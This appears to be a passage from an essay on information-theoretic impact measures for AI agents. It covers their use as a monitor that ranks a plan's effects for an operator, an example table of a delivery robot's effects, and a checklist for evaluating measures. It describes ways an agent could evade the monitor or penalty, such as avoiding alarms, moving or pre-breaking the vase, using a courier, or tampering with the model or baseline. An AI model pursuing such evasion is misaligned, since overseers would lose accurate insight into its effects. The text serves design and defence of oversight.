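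Rewarding mutual information and penalizing it can both make sense, because they apply to different kinds of influence. C-STEP rewards a drone's influence over its own position, while an impact penalty is meant to limit influence over other people's vases, houses and decisions. A penalty on all influence would be lower when a car skids on ice than when the driver has control, even though the skidding car may hit someone.

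A designer could therefore reward a robot for control over its own movement, penalise its effects on everything outside the task, and separately protect the influence of the people nearby. These aims can conflict. Where the short and long paths divide, the robot has the most freedom to choose its route, and for the same reason it still has influence over the vase.

### Using the measure as a monitor

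An overseer can keep the measure out of the reward and use it to decide which effects of a plan a person should review. Before the agent acts, a separate model predicts the state of each part of the world with and without the plan. It ranks the differences by size in bits, and an operator reviews the largest first.

If the impact score has no effect on the reward, training gives the robot no reason to break or move the vase just to lower the score. The incentive returns if designers train the robot on the operator's approvals or keep whichever version causes the fewest alarms. A robot that can plan may also try to avoid an alarm that would delay its delivery, even if training never penalized alarms. The monitor should therefore be separate from the agent, and designers should test it against agents that try to evade it.

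Monitoring also makes some errors less harmful. Suppose a cat would break the vase half the time, and the robot's plan prevents this. The on/off score is 0.311 bits, the same as if the robot had created a 50% chance of breaking an otherwise safe vase. A penalty would discourage the robot from protecting the vase, while an operator could quickly approve the plan.

But a ranking by bits still doesn't account for the size of an effect, as with the button that cuts power to a million houses. The table below shows a list an operator might get for a delivery along the short path, assuming a vase costs £40 and a house fire costs £300,000.

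| Effect | Probability with the plan | Probability without it | On/off score (bits) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel delivered | 1 | 0 | 1 | None |
| Wheel counter changed | 1 | 0 | 1 | None |
| Vase broken | 0.5 | 0 | 0.311 | £20 |
| House fire | 0.001 | 0 | 0.0005 | £300 |

The fire ranks last by bits even though it has the highest expected cost, and an operator who reviews only effects above 0.01 bits never sees it. A second ranking by cost, lives or some other unit would put the fire near the top, but it can only include effects that somebody has thought to value. The ranking by bits is still useful because it can include changes that nobody had listed. An operator should see the top of both lists, with effects that reveal the same fact grouped together so that a hundred copies of a log entry don't crowd out other effects.

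The closest evidence for this use is the earlier experiment in which Song and colleagues' estimator picked out valid administrator logins. It did not test whether an operator with such a list would catch harmful plans, or how many false alarms there would be.

### A checklist for judging a proposed measure

- **Choices.** Ask which actions vary and where their probabilities come from. Then ask for the score of an agent that does the same harmful thing every time. If it is zero, the measure is unsuitable as a penalty.
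- **Variables and times.** Check that the measure covers delayed effects and that its resolution distinguishes a broken vase from an intact one.
- **Observer.** Find out what the observer knows and can compute, and whether the agent predicts better.
- **Causes.** Try a case where a common cause links the action to the outcome, and a perfect regulator such as the heater robot. The first should score zero and the second should not.
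- **Error.** Ask whether the estimate is an upper bound, as a penalty or cap requires.
- **Task.** Check that the robot can do its job within the limit, and that the allowance for the task does not also excuse harm that comes with it.
- **Evasion.** Score the robot when it breaks the vase first, moves it, sends a courier or has a backup. A score that falls while the risk stays the same or rises is a warning.
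- **Size.** Compare two effects with the same probabilities and very different consequences. If their scores are equal, something else must measure the size.
- **Weight or cap.** Ask for a graph of actual harm at several settings, including very high ones, and for the total allowed over the agent's whole period of use.
- **Tampering.** Find out who runs the calculation and whether the agent can change its model, its data or its baseline.
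- **Evidence.** Look for tests in which a capable agent had a reason to lower the score. Success in rewarding influence, or in measuring agents that had no such reason, is not a test of the penalty.
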